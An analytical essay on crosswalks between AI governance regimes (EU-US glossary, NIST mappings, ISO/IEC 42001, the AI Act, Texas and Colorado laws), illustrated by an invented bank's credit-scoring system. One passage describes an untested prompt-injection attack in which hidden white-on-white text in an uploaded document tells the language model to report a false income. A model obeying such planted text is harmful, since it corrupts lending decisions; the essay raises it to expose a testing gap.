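The EU and the United States made the most ambitious attempt to join two vocabularies, through their Trade and Technology Council. In May 2023 its experts presented 65 terms, which they had chosen as essential to managing AI by risk. They did not aim at complete harmonisation, and accepted that the two legal systems would sometimes need different definitions. For some terms, such as reliability, they took one side's wording, and for others they joined the two or wrote their own. The first edition from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council has these entries for the words that matter most here:

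| Term | EU source | US source | What the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Technical robustness that suits the context, and robustness "from a social perspective" | Ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances | A definition that joins the two |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents from machine learning | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The US source, which comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
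| Opacity | Lack of transparency about how a system reaches a result | Processes, outputs or behaviour that are unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders | The US source |

The social half of robustness concerns whether a system duly takes into account the context and environment in which it operates. The bank's test of its payslip classifier on noisy scans is evidence only for the technical half, but the bank might also study how loan officers treat a low score, which would address the social half. The experts also weakened the technical half when they combined the definitions. The EU source required technical robustness to be appropriate to the context, such as the field of application, but the experts replaced that condition with the ISO/IEC wording, which lets the tester choose the circumstances.

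The experts' choice on safety excluded more. The EU source describes accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may arise when developers specify the wrong objective or take too little care over the learning process. The hiring tool that marks people down for career breaks arguably fits that description, since nobody intended the harm and it came from what the tool had learned. Under the definition the experts chose, as under NIST's, the tool counts as safe. But their definition is also wider in one way, because it covers failures unrelated to machine learning, such as a forklift's brake cable snapping. The choice is defensible because the list deals with discrimination in a separate entry, but a supplier can't cite "the definition of safety agreed by the EU and the US" as evidence of fair treatment.

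The list has no entry for transparency, only a remark that opacity is usually its opposite. Read literally, the definition of opacity applies only if *all* stakeholders find a feature unavailable or incomprehensible, so a scoring system that its developer understands but a refused applicant doesn't would not be opaque. The EU source is more helpful because it makes a distinction that the agreed wording has lost, between how a system works as a whole, how programmers turned the algorithm into code, and how the program ran in a particular case. An applicant mainly needs to know the last of these.

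The experts set aside another 41 terms, including "risk", "harm", "incident" and "artificial intelligence", to avoid interfering with laws and other official processes that were still defining them. This leaves a gap in the finished entries, because the joined definition of robustness refers to "unintentional harm" and the list doesn't define harm.

The Commission and NIST invited comments on the original 65 terms from 27 October to 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council experts then added 13 terms and amended 24 in a second edition, published in April 2024. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. That interpretation is generous, because a few dozen contributors with four weeks to respond will concentrate on the terms that affect them and may not have examined the rest.

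The definitions of robustness and safety are unchanged from 2023. The definition of opacity now also covers the provenance of datasets but keeps the phrase "all stakeholders". Four of the new entries (AI system, life cycle, training data and deep fake) came from the pending list, with definitions from the OECD or the AI Act. "Risk" remained undefined, although the text of the Act that the experts cite already defined it. Because the second edition prints only new and amended terms, readers need the first edition to find the agreed meaning of robustness.

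The work seems to have stalled after the experts delivered the second edition for a ministerial meeting in Leuven. USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) dates the meeting to 4 and 5 April. The European Commission's timeline of the council has no entry after September 2024, when senior officials took stock of the cooperation. In *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM expected the council to matter less under the new president. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) writes that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance, but that political rhetoric now hampers even nominally apolitical topics. A shared glossary is arguably one of those topics.

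### What the Japan-US pair records

NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published their crosswalk of terms in April 2024 and their crosswalk of concepts that September. In the crosswalk of terms, NIST says the Japanese guidelines don't define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and don't clearly mention resilience. The guidelines use "transparency" more broadly than NIST does, to cover disclosing information in general and making systems verifiable, though only within a reasonable scope. They also define "human-centric" and three other terms that NIST's framework doesn't define.

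The crosswalk of concepts covers 39 topics and records differences between NIST and the Japanese guidelines on six. NIST puts more emphasis on attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, on regular monitoring for drift (a gradual change that makes a model less accurate), and on including people from several disciplines. The Japanese guidelines suggest incentives for reporting problems after deployment and give more detail on securing pre-trained models. The two also differ on decommissioning.

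For the other 33 topics, including safety, transparency, and validity and reliability, the entry is "No differences noted". NIST explains in a footnote that this means only that the comparison found no *major* conceptual differences, and that smaller ones may exist.

The 33 topics include "secure and resilient" and "explainability and interpretability". The earlier crosswalk recorded no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines and no definition of explainability or interpretability. Both crosswalks can be right, because a document may cover a topic without defining the term for it. But a company that reads only the crosswalk of concepts could conclude that a resilience report written for NIST meets a matching Japanese expectation, even though that expectation might be hard to find in the text of the guidelines.

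### The mappings on NIST's list

NIST (2023) describes alignment with international standards as a top priority, and NIST collects mappings to its framework on a public page, *Crosswalk Documents*. The page now has a dozen entries, from NIST staff, foreign agencies, a standards committee, a university, Microsoft and a software trade association. According to the page's disclaimer, a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other resource, or "that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

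Singapore has two entries, both for AI Verify, a testing framework from its Infocomm Media Development Authority. NIST mapped its framework to AI Verify in October 2023, and the agency mapped NIST's generative AI profile to AI Verify in May 2025. A crosswalk to a testing framework could be more useful than one to a management standard, because a company that has run tests has results as well as procedures. The company would still have to find out whether those results are good enough for whoever asks to see them.

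Microsoft's mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 is the most detailed of the ISO/IEC ones. It lists at least one related clause for each of the 72 items in NIST's framework, which makes coverage look complete, but some of the matches are loose. For instance, it matches NIST's item on taking systems out of service safely only to "AI system operation and monitoring". For safety, but not for security and resilience, the mapping includes ISO/IEC 42001's item on verification and validation, where one would expect to find test results.

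INCITS/AI, a US committee on AI standards, mapped two other standards in August 2025. One of them, ISO/IEC 42005, is about assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves 8 of the framework's 19 categories blank, including all four under "manage", the function for acting on risks. The blanks make it more useful than Microsoft's full table, because a company that has finished an impact assessment can see that it will need other evidence of how it treats the risks it found.

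The mapping to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on risk management, has only four rows, one for each function in NIST's framework. The "Govern" row lists many clauses but doesn't show which clause relates to which of the 19 items under that function. NIST says in a note that one ISO/IEC clause, on communication and consultation, has no counterpart in the framework. This is debatable, because the framework has a category on engagement with people affected by or involved in AI.

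### Where a coverage percentage comes from

The matches in a crosswalk are easy to count, and some publishers report coverage as a percentage. TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers 39.5% of EU AI Act* (2026) gives its figure in the title, while Braidwood's *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act* puts coverage of the Act's high-risk requirements at about 70–80%. Both companies sell compliance products, and neither figure is good evidence of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth, but comparing them helps show how people arrive at such numbers.

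TheArtOfService divides the Act into 43 items and ISO/IEC 42001 into 38. Across two pages, TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act* and TheArtOfService's *EU AI Act vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the company gives four percentages for the same pair of documents:

| Items counted | Items with some related item in the other document | Items that existing evidence would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 43 in the AI Act | 42 (98%) | 17 (39.5%) |
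| 38 in ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 (100%) | 22 (57.9%) |

The figures depend on which document's items are counted and what counts as a match. The page for companies that start from ISO/IEC 42001 has "100% coverage" at the top, which means that every control in the standard relates to something in the Act, not that the standard covers the whole Act. The same page reports zero gaps in one place and 45 gaps among 38 controls in another. An AI model judged the matches, and a practitioner reviews them only on request.

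Braidwood doesn't explain how he calculated his range. He rates six areas, which correspond to Articles 9 to 14 of the Act, and finds high alignment in four and partial in two. Counting each partial match as half gives 5 out of 6, or 83%. But he says his figure covers Articles 9 to 15, although his detailed mapping has no row for Article 15. If ISO/IEC 42001 scored zero on that article, the result would be 5 out of 7, or 71%.

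Part of the gap between 39.5% and 70–80% comes from a difference in scope. For items on high-risk classification and requirements, TheArtOfService's stricter count gives 66.7%, not far below Braidwood's range. Its total is lower because the 43 items also cover topics such as notified bodies and conformity assessment, which a management standard barely covers.

The two companies also reach different conclusions about human oversight. Braidwood finds high alignment, while TheArtOfService counts the subject as a gap despite listing three related ISO/IEC controls. The stricter verdict is more convincing because Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, and a staff policy on responsible use doesn't show that the software has a way to override a score. Microsoft's mapping also lists three ISO/IEC counterparts for its item on oversight processes,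 but none of them is among TheArtOfService's three. The mappings start from different texts, which explains some of the difference, but much also depends on the person or program that matches the provisions.

### One file, two counts

In an invented example of the effect of counting, the bank with the credit-scoring system compares the file supporting its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with 12 requirements of the AI Act.

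| Requirement (article) | Related item in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the bank's file contains | Would it suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | AI risk assessment | An assessment of risks to the bank's profits | No |
| Checks for bias in data (10) | Quality of data | A procedure, but no results | No |
| Technical documentation (11) | Technical documentation | Design documents without test reports | No |
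| Automatic logs (12) | Recording of event logs | Every score, with its time and model version | Yes |
| Instructions for use (13) | Information for users | A guide with purpose, error rates and limits | Yes |
| Human oversight (14) | Processes for responsible use | A staff policy; the software has no override | No |
| Accuracy (15) | Verification and validation | 95% on clean payslips | Yes |
| Robustness to faults (15) | Verification and validation | 92% on noisy payslips | Yes |
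| Resilience to attacks (15) | Verification and validation | 40% on attacked payslips | No |
| Declaration of conformity (47) | None | Nothing | No |
| Registration in the EU database (49) | None | Nothing | No |
| Reports of serious incidents (73) | Communication of incidents | A plan for telling customers, but not authorities | No |

Some related clause: 10 of 12 = 83%

Evidence would suffice: 4 of 12 = 33%

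The bank could truthfully advertise either number. The row on attacks best shows why the numbers differ. It has a related clause and a test report, so a count of documents would treat it as covered, but the report shows that the classifier fails.

Even with the same evidence, the stricter count depends on how the bank draws up the list. If the bank merged accuracy, robustness and attacks into one row for Article 15, that row would fail because of the attacks, and the strict result would be 2 of 10, or 20%. If it instead kept those rows separate and left out the declaration and the registration as formalities, the result would be 4 of 10, or 40%, and every remaining row would have a related clause. The "yes" for accuracy and for robustness also assumes that a regulator would accept the bank's own limits, which no harmonised standard yet supports. Without those two, only 2 of the original 12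 remain, or 17%.

A percentage also gives each row the same weight. Registering the system might take an afternoon, while making the classifier resist forged payslips could take a year and might not succeed. A manager who needs a budget should work from the eight rows marked "no" rather than the 33%.

### Five checks before relying on a crosswalk

Judging a crosswalk starts with checking which versions of the two documents it maps. Microsoft mapped the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and a final draft usually changes little before publication. INCITS/AI mapped ISO/IEC 42005 at an earlier draft stage, when a good deal can still change. The NIST references may soon need checking too, because the revision of version 1.0 could remove its category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion and renumber later items.

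A crosswalk's direction matters because its rows follow the document it starts from. Microsoft's table starts from the NIST items, so it shows where ISO/IEC 42001 relates to each one, but not what else ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The bank needs a table with one row for each requirement of the AI Act, because a requirement without a row is easy to forget.

A good crosswalk also records how strong each match is. The three ISO/IEC mappings described above have no column for this, so a nearly identical requirement looks the same as a vague resemblance between headings. A reader can add the column by asking, for each pair, the same six questions used to compare a term across regimes. For most rows, two or three answers will be enough to tell whether the pair shares a requirement or only a topic.

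A crosswalk should show where a requirement has no counterpart, whether with a separate column, a note or a blank cell. If a table shows no gaps, its author probably stretched some matches, since two bodies with different aims are unlikely to write equivalent documents.

A reader should also check who wrote a crosswalk and who reviewed it. Braidwood calls automatic logging the largest gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act, and his company sells automatic logging. The gap may well be real, but a reader should confirm it in Article 12. NIST staff review every submission to the agency's page, but NIST's conditions cover only how accurately it reflects NIST's own framework, not the document on the other side of the mapping. Microsoft's table has mistakes on that other side. It labels item B.2.2 "AI policy" in most places and "Customers" in one. The conditions also call for a resource that is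 free for anyone to use online, but ISO and IEC sell their standards, so many readers can't look up which label is right.

| Crosswalk | Version of the other document | Starts from | Strength of match | Gaps shown | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, concepts | Published guidelines | NIST's topics | Short remarks | Six differences | NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final draft | NIST's items | Not given | None | Microsoft |
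| ISO/IEC 42005 | Draft | NIST's categories | Not given | Eight blanks | INCITS/AI |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published standard | NIST's functions | Not given | One clause | INCITS/AI |
| TheArtOfService | Published standard and Act | Either side | Two levels | Yes, in full only for buyers | A vendor, using an AI model |

### What crosswalks have achieved

There is little evidence that crosswalks bring regimes closer together by changing their definitions. EU and US experts wrote a joint definition of robustness, but neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework has adopted it. Influence has mostly run the other way, with the second edition of the EU-US list borrowing from the Act and the OECD. Regimes have converged most clearly on the definition of an AI system, but that owes more to the OECD than to any crosswalk.

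Mutual recognition goes further than a crosswalk, because it means that an authority under one regime accepts evidence from another without a fresh assessment. No crosswalk on NIST's list has that effect, and the agency's disclaimer rules out reading a listing that way. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management even though the standard shares many clauses with the AI Act. Recognition does exist in places, such as between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But providers can rely on it only because legislators provided for it, and even a perfect private mapping couldn't have given them that right.

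The claim that crosswalks save work is the most plausible of the three, but nobody seems to have measured it well. Braidwood says certified organisations can comply with the AI Act 30–40% faster, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. TheArtOfService is more careful and lets readers supply their own estimate of the hours each control takes. At 8 hours each, the 17 controls it counts as covered would save 136 hours. That figure is still not a measurement, and it assumes that a control someone has already met takes no further work. The bank would still have to collect the logs, update the guide and explain to a regulator why a 3-point fall in accuracy is acceptable.

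A fair test of a crosswalk would give two teams the same evidence file and list of requirements, let only one team use the crosswalk, and compare the hours they spent and the gaps they missed. The missed gaps would matter more, because a team that trusts a table that looks complete may finish sooner by checking less.

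## When compliance with one regime hides a gap under another

Suppose that by December 2026 the bank with the credit-scoring system holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a NIST risk profile, which records how it applied the AI RMF to this system. The company whose language model it uses has published a safety framework and a system card. The bank sells the system to other lenders and uses it for its own loans, so from December 2027 it will count as both the provider and a deployer of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Its managers want to know how much of this documentation they can reuse for the AI Act.

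The system has three parts. The language model reads an applicant's documents and records their income, debts and employment. The payslip classifier looks for forgeries. A scoring step then turns the results into points out of 100, and staff refuse anyone below 40. Everything in the bank's file is true, but several documents could easily be mistaken for proof of something they don't cover.

### What the certificate proves

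ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with NIST's framework and the AI Act, reports that an accredited body audits the organisation and that a certificate usually lasts three years, with annual checks. The certificate is good evidence that the bank has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks by a set procedure, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The standard also calls for an impact assessment when a system could seriously affect people. But it doesn't define which risks are high or unacceptable. That depends on the context, a contract or the law, so the bank can keep its certificate while its classifier misjudges 60% of attacked payslips.

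The misreading can start in an ordinary sales process. A salesperson at the bank ticks "yes" on a lender's purchasing form to confirm that "the product" is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The lender's records then list the scoring system as certified, although no such product certificate exists. Anyone who reads those records the next year will probably see only the tick, without the certificate itself.

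A buyer can guard against this by asking for the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability. The scope shows which activities the audit covered. The bank defines it, so it might include the fraud department and leave out the lending team. The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the bank has adopted. Neither document contains test results, so a buyer who needs them has to ask for the test report.

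### Differences that no mapping removes

Dhiman, a technical programme manager, argues that many crosswalks obscure how the regimes differ in their legal status, in what they govern and in their concept of risk.

One commentator calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with a statute. Harmonised standards are the exception, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

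When one regime governs the organisation and another governs the system, evidence of compliance with the first may not show compliance with the second. The bank might have an excellent company-wide procedure for checking data, which would satisfy a certification auditor, but Article 10 of the Act requires a check of the data used to develop this particular system.

The conceptions of risk differ so much that the bank gets three different answers about the same system. The €60,000 loss comes from the earlier example of 300 wrongful refusals a year.

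| Regime | What decides the answer | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Whether Annex III lists the use | High-risk |
| NIST's framework | Measured harm, compared with the bank's own tolerance | 3% wrongly refused, against a limit of 4%: acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect on the bank's objectives | A loss of €60,000 a year: minor |

Dhiman recommends recording all three answers, so that a favourable internal measurement never replaces the legal classification. This is sound advice, since nobody can average a legal category, a percentage and a sum of money. But he overstates the contrast between the Act's fixed list and NIST's measurement in context. The list determines who has duties, and one of those duties, under Article 9, is to assess the particular system's risks throughout its life. The bank's NIST measurements are useful for that assessment.

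As a remedy, the paper also proposes sorting all the evidence into eight domains that stay the same when laws change. Some of these domains are broad enough to hide gaps themselves. Accuracy, robustness and security share a domain, so a bank that filed a test on noisy scans could mark that domain complete without testing any attacks. The transparency domain covers technical documents, logs, instructions and notices, but omits Article 86, the right to an explanation. Dhiman would also trace each control to the individual clauses behind it, which should catch such omissions if done carefully.

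The scheme is conceptual, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated it through field studies or experiments. His credit-scoring example lists the documents a lender should keep, such as bias evaluations and decision logs, but contains no results, so it can't show whether the scheme would find a fault like those in the bank's file.

### The file against the Act

The next table lists the Act's duties on risk, transparency and robustness alongside the closest evidence in the bank's file. "Fully" means the bank could use the evidence as it stands, although an authority might still find the performance too low.

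| Duty (article) | Closest evidence | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (9) | Impact assessment for ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | It mentions wrongful refusals, but not how often they happen or to whom |
| Keep the remaining risk acceptable (9) | 3% wrongful refusals, in the NIST profile | Partly | The measurement is useful, but the 4% limit is the bank's own and applies only to the average |
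| Technical documentation (11) | Design documents; the developer's system card | Partly | Neither reports tests of the whole system |
| Logs (12) | Score, time and model version for each application | Fully | The records already concern this system |
| Instructions for lenders (13) | User guide with purpose, error rates and limits | Fully | It has the right content for the right readers |
| Accuracy (15) | 3% wrongful refusals; 95% on clean payslips | Fully | The bank measured both on its own system |
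| Robustness to faults (15) | 92% on noisy payslips | Partly | It covers one kind of fault in one component |
| Control of feedback loops (15) | Defaults among borrowers | Not at all | People the bank refused are missing from the data |
| Consistent performance over time (15) | System card for an updated language model | Not at all | The developer tested the model, not the bank's system |
| Resistance to attacks (15) | 40% on attacked payslips; the developer's jailbreak tests | Not at all | The bank's test shows a failure, and the developer tested other attacks |
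| Notice to applicants (26) | None | Not at all | The file is for staff, lenders and auditors |
| Explanation of a refusal (86) | Average weight of each factor, in the NIST profile | Partly | An average doesn't explain one person's refusal |

This is stricter on the row about faults than the count in the section on crosswalks, where the test on noisy payslips was accepted. That test is evidence, but Article 15 also covers blank fields, mistyped salaries and failures in connected systems.

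### A limit that the bank set for itself

Since NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, the bank decided that the system could wrongly refuse up to 4% of creditworthy applicants. To find the actual rate, it had to lend to a random sample of people the system would have refused, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It then extrapolated the result to a year's applications.

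| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Several part-time jobs | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The NIST profile contains only the bottom row, with the remark "within tolerance". Applicants with several part-time jobs, most of whom are women in this example, are six times as likely as the others to be wrongly refused. Article 9 requires the bank to assess this risk to the fundamental right to non-discrimination.

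The limit could hide a much larger difference. It allows 400 wrongful refusals in all. If applicants with one employer account for 180 of them, the remaining 220 could all fall on the 1,000 people with several jobs:

Highest rate for people with several jobs = (400 − 180) / 1,000 = 22%

The bank would still be within its tolerance, so an assessor who sees "within tolerance" in a NIST profile needs to know who set the limit and whether anyone has checked it for separate groups.

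### Information for the wrong reader

Lenders have the user guide, and the certification auditor has seen the procedures. Anyone can read the developer's system card, which covers in detail whether the model helps people make weapons but has no information about a refused applicant's loan.

The NIST profile includes an explanation of the scores, so the compliance team marked transparency as complete. On average, debts account for 35% of the variation in scores between applicants, and length of employment for 20%. If the classifier mistook the genuine payslip of an applicant with no debts for a forgery, these averages would lead her to look for a problem with debts she doesn't have. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the main elements of the decision in her own case, which here means the mistake about the payslip.

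NIST's framework is only partly at fault. It includes an item on giving end users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes. If the bank had acted on that item, the applicant would have had a way to appeal, and the bank might have discovered that its classifier was rejecting genuine payslips. But the framework is voluntary, and the bank left the item out of its profile.

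### Tests of something else

The developer's system card describes the language model as "robust" and reports that it refuses 99% of harmful requests. The bank's staff copied this into the file under Article 15. But the testers tried to get instructions for weapons. A dishonest borrower might instead upload a document with white-on-white text that tells the model to report an income of €90,000. Neither the developer nor the bank has tested for this kind of attack.

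NIST's framework would also have helped here, because it calls for organisations to measure performance in conditions similar to actual use and to document how far the results generalise. A careful profile would have included a line such as "not tested against hidden text", which would have been more useful to an assessor than the word "robust".

A model's result can also improve while the system gets worse. Suppose the developer's system card for a new version shows that the share of misread figures has fallen from 2% to 1%, and the bank switches to it without further tests. The old version converted monthly salaries into yearly ones, but the new version copies the figure as printed, and one payslip in twenty gives only the monthly amount. The scoring step treats every figure as a yearly salary, so these applicants now appear to earn a twelfth of their real income.

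Wrong incomes before the update = 2%

Wrong incomes after the update ≈ 1% + 5% = 6%

The error rate has halved by the developer's measure but tripled by the bank's. The developer's test was fair, because the model copied the printed figure correctly. Only a test of the complete system would have revealed the problem, and Article 15 requires that system to perform consistently throughout its life.

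Feedback loops are harder to detect, because wrongful refusals never enter the data the scoring step learns from. The record of defaults could look excellent because the system is too strict with people who have several jobs. The random sample that revealed the 12% rate is a good safeguard, but the bank would have to repeat it regularly.

### How much of this has happened

An example about an invented bank can show how a gap might stay hidden, but not how often that happens. Few cases are documented. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no authority has enforced them, and few outsiders see a company's compliance file.

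The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management is the clearest official finding, but it doesn't show that anyone relied on the wrong document or came to harm. GPT-6 Astra is closer to a real case, since it met OpenAI's standard for release and then did badly in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't show that a customer misread a document. Dieselgate differs from the bank's case because it involved cheating.

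The claim that mismatched terms do harm therefore rests mostly on reasoning. Dhiman proposes applying his scheme to real systems and comparing the gaps it finds with those found by teams handling each regime separately. This comparison would provide some of the missing evidence, though it would also test his own scheme.

### Laws that let one regime count towards another

A legislature can give evidence from one regime a legal effect under another, and two American states have tried this with NIST's guidance.

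The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation, or through testing, including tests in which people try to attack the system. An internal review counts only if the company also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

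A company that follows NIST's advice closely but never discovers its violation gets no protection from this clause, so the clause is narrower than the safe harbor for substantial compliance that the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes. The meaning of substantial compliance is also unclear. The generative AI profile suggests more than 200 actions, and NIST certifies nobody, so a court might have to decide how many are enough. The clause may rarely matter, because the attorney general must in any case give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time.

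If the bank opened a branch in Dallas, its refusals of people with several jobs would probably not violate the Texas AI law. The law prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A federally insured bank that complies with all banking laws also counts as complying with this prohibition. The NIST profile would still be useful if someone complained, because the attorney general could ask for the system's performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring arrangements, much of which the bank already has on file.

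The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that deployed high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A company could defend itself against the attorney general if it had discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It could instead comply with another recognised framework that was at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements. The company had to prove that it met these conditions, and the defence did not apply to claims under other laws.

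The requirement to discover and cure the violation would have prevented the misreading at the centre of the bank's case. The bank could not have used its certificate and NIST profile as a defence while the 3% average hid the 12% rate, because it had corrected nothing. The Texas clause mentions discovering a violation but not curing it.

The Colorado law would also have accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". An AI Act assessment that analysed discrimination might have qualified, but the calculation that wrongful refusals cost the bank €60,000 a year would not have.

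Nobody ever used these provisions, because the law was never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no defence based on NIST or ISO/IEC documents. Developers must give deployers information about a system's uses and limitations. Deployers must notify consumers and, after an unfavourable decision, let them correct their data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with this law doesn't excuse a breach of any other law.

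US federal law already requires lenders to notify people whom they refuse credit. In Colorado, that notice will count under the new state law only if it also meets the state's requirements, such as a plain description of the system's role in the decision. A lender could add any missing information to its existing letter instead of sending a second one. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the new law in their insurance business.

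Businesses want more of this kind of recognition. In its October *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that parts of the state's draft rules differ unnecessarily from similar federal and state frameworks (Crenshaw, 2026). It also asked for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties.

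The rule on credit notices is a better model than a defence that names a framework, because compliance depends on whether the letter contains the required information. Checking this takes more work because someone has to compare the letter with the law, a step the bank skipped when it marked transparency as complete.

### The case against blaming the words

A compliance officer could fairly reply that the bank's problems have little to do with terminology. Regimes with different purposes need different definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 is useful because it suits both a hospital and a games studio, which it would no longer do if it set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Engineers need a narrow definition of harm to work out how reliable a forklift's brake must be. Texas and the EU treat unequal results differently because their legislators disagree about what to prohibit, and a shared glossary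 would only make that disagreement harder to see.

The overlap also saves work. The bank can reuse its logs, user guide and accuracy measurements, and the management system behind its certificate gives it staff and procedures for correcting the rest. Dhiman finds that all three regimes he compares call for risk management, documentation, human oversight, attention to suppliers and control over a system's whole life. He argues for a single register that links each piece of evidence to every rule it serves. That seems better than three separate files, although he leaves measuring the savings to future work.

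The most serious part of the reply is that gaps come from weak requirements and weak enforcement, and the case largely supports this. The classifier fails against attacks regardless of what the test is called. Applicants receive no notice because the bank has never had to send one. Nobody retested the system after the language model changed. NIST's framework has an item on evaluating fairness and bias, which would have revealed the 12% rate, but the bank was free to ignore it. Even the AI Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", without giving a figure. A common set of definitions would not have fixed any of these problems.

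But the words do help explain why nobody noticed. The purchasing form recorded a certified product, the word "robust" went from the system card into the file on Article 15, and "within tolerance" discouraged anyone from looking behind the average. These mistakes have a cost while they last. If the system treated applicants with several jobs like everyone else, it would wrongly refuse 20 of them a year instead of 120:

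Additional people wrongly refused = 1,000 × (12% − 2%) = 100 a year

The reply is therefore right about where most gaps come from, but the mismatch in terms can still do harm, and how much depends on how strong the requirements are. If regulators made lenders report wrongful refusals for each group of applicants, the 12% rate would come to light however the bank defined risk. Until they do, those 100 people depend on someone at the bank asking what "within tolerance" means and splitting the sample by type of employment.
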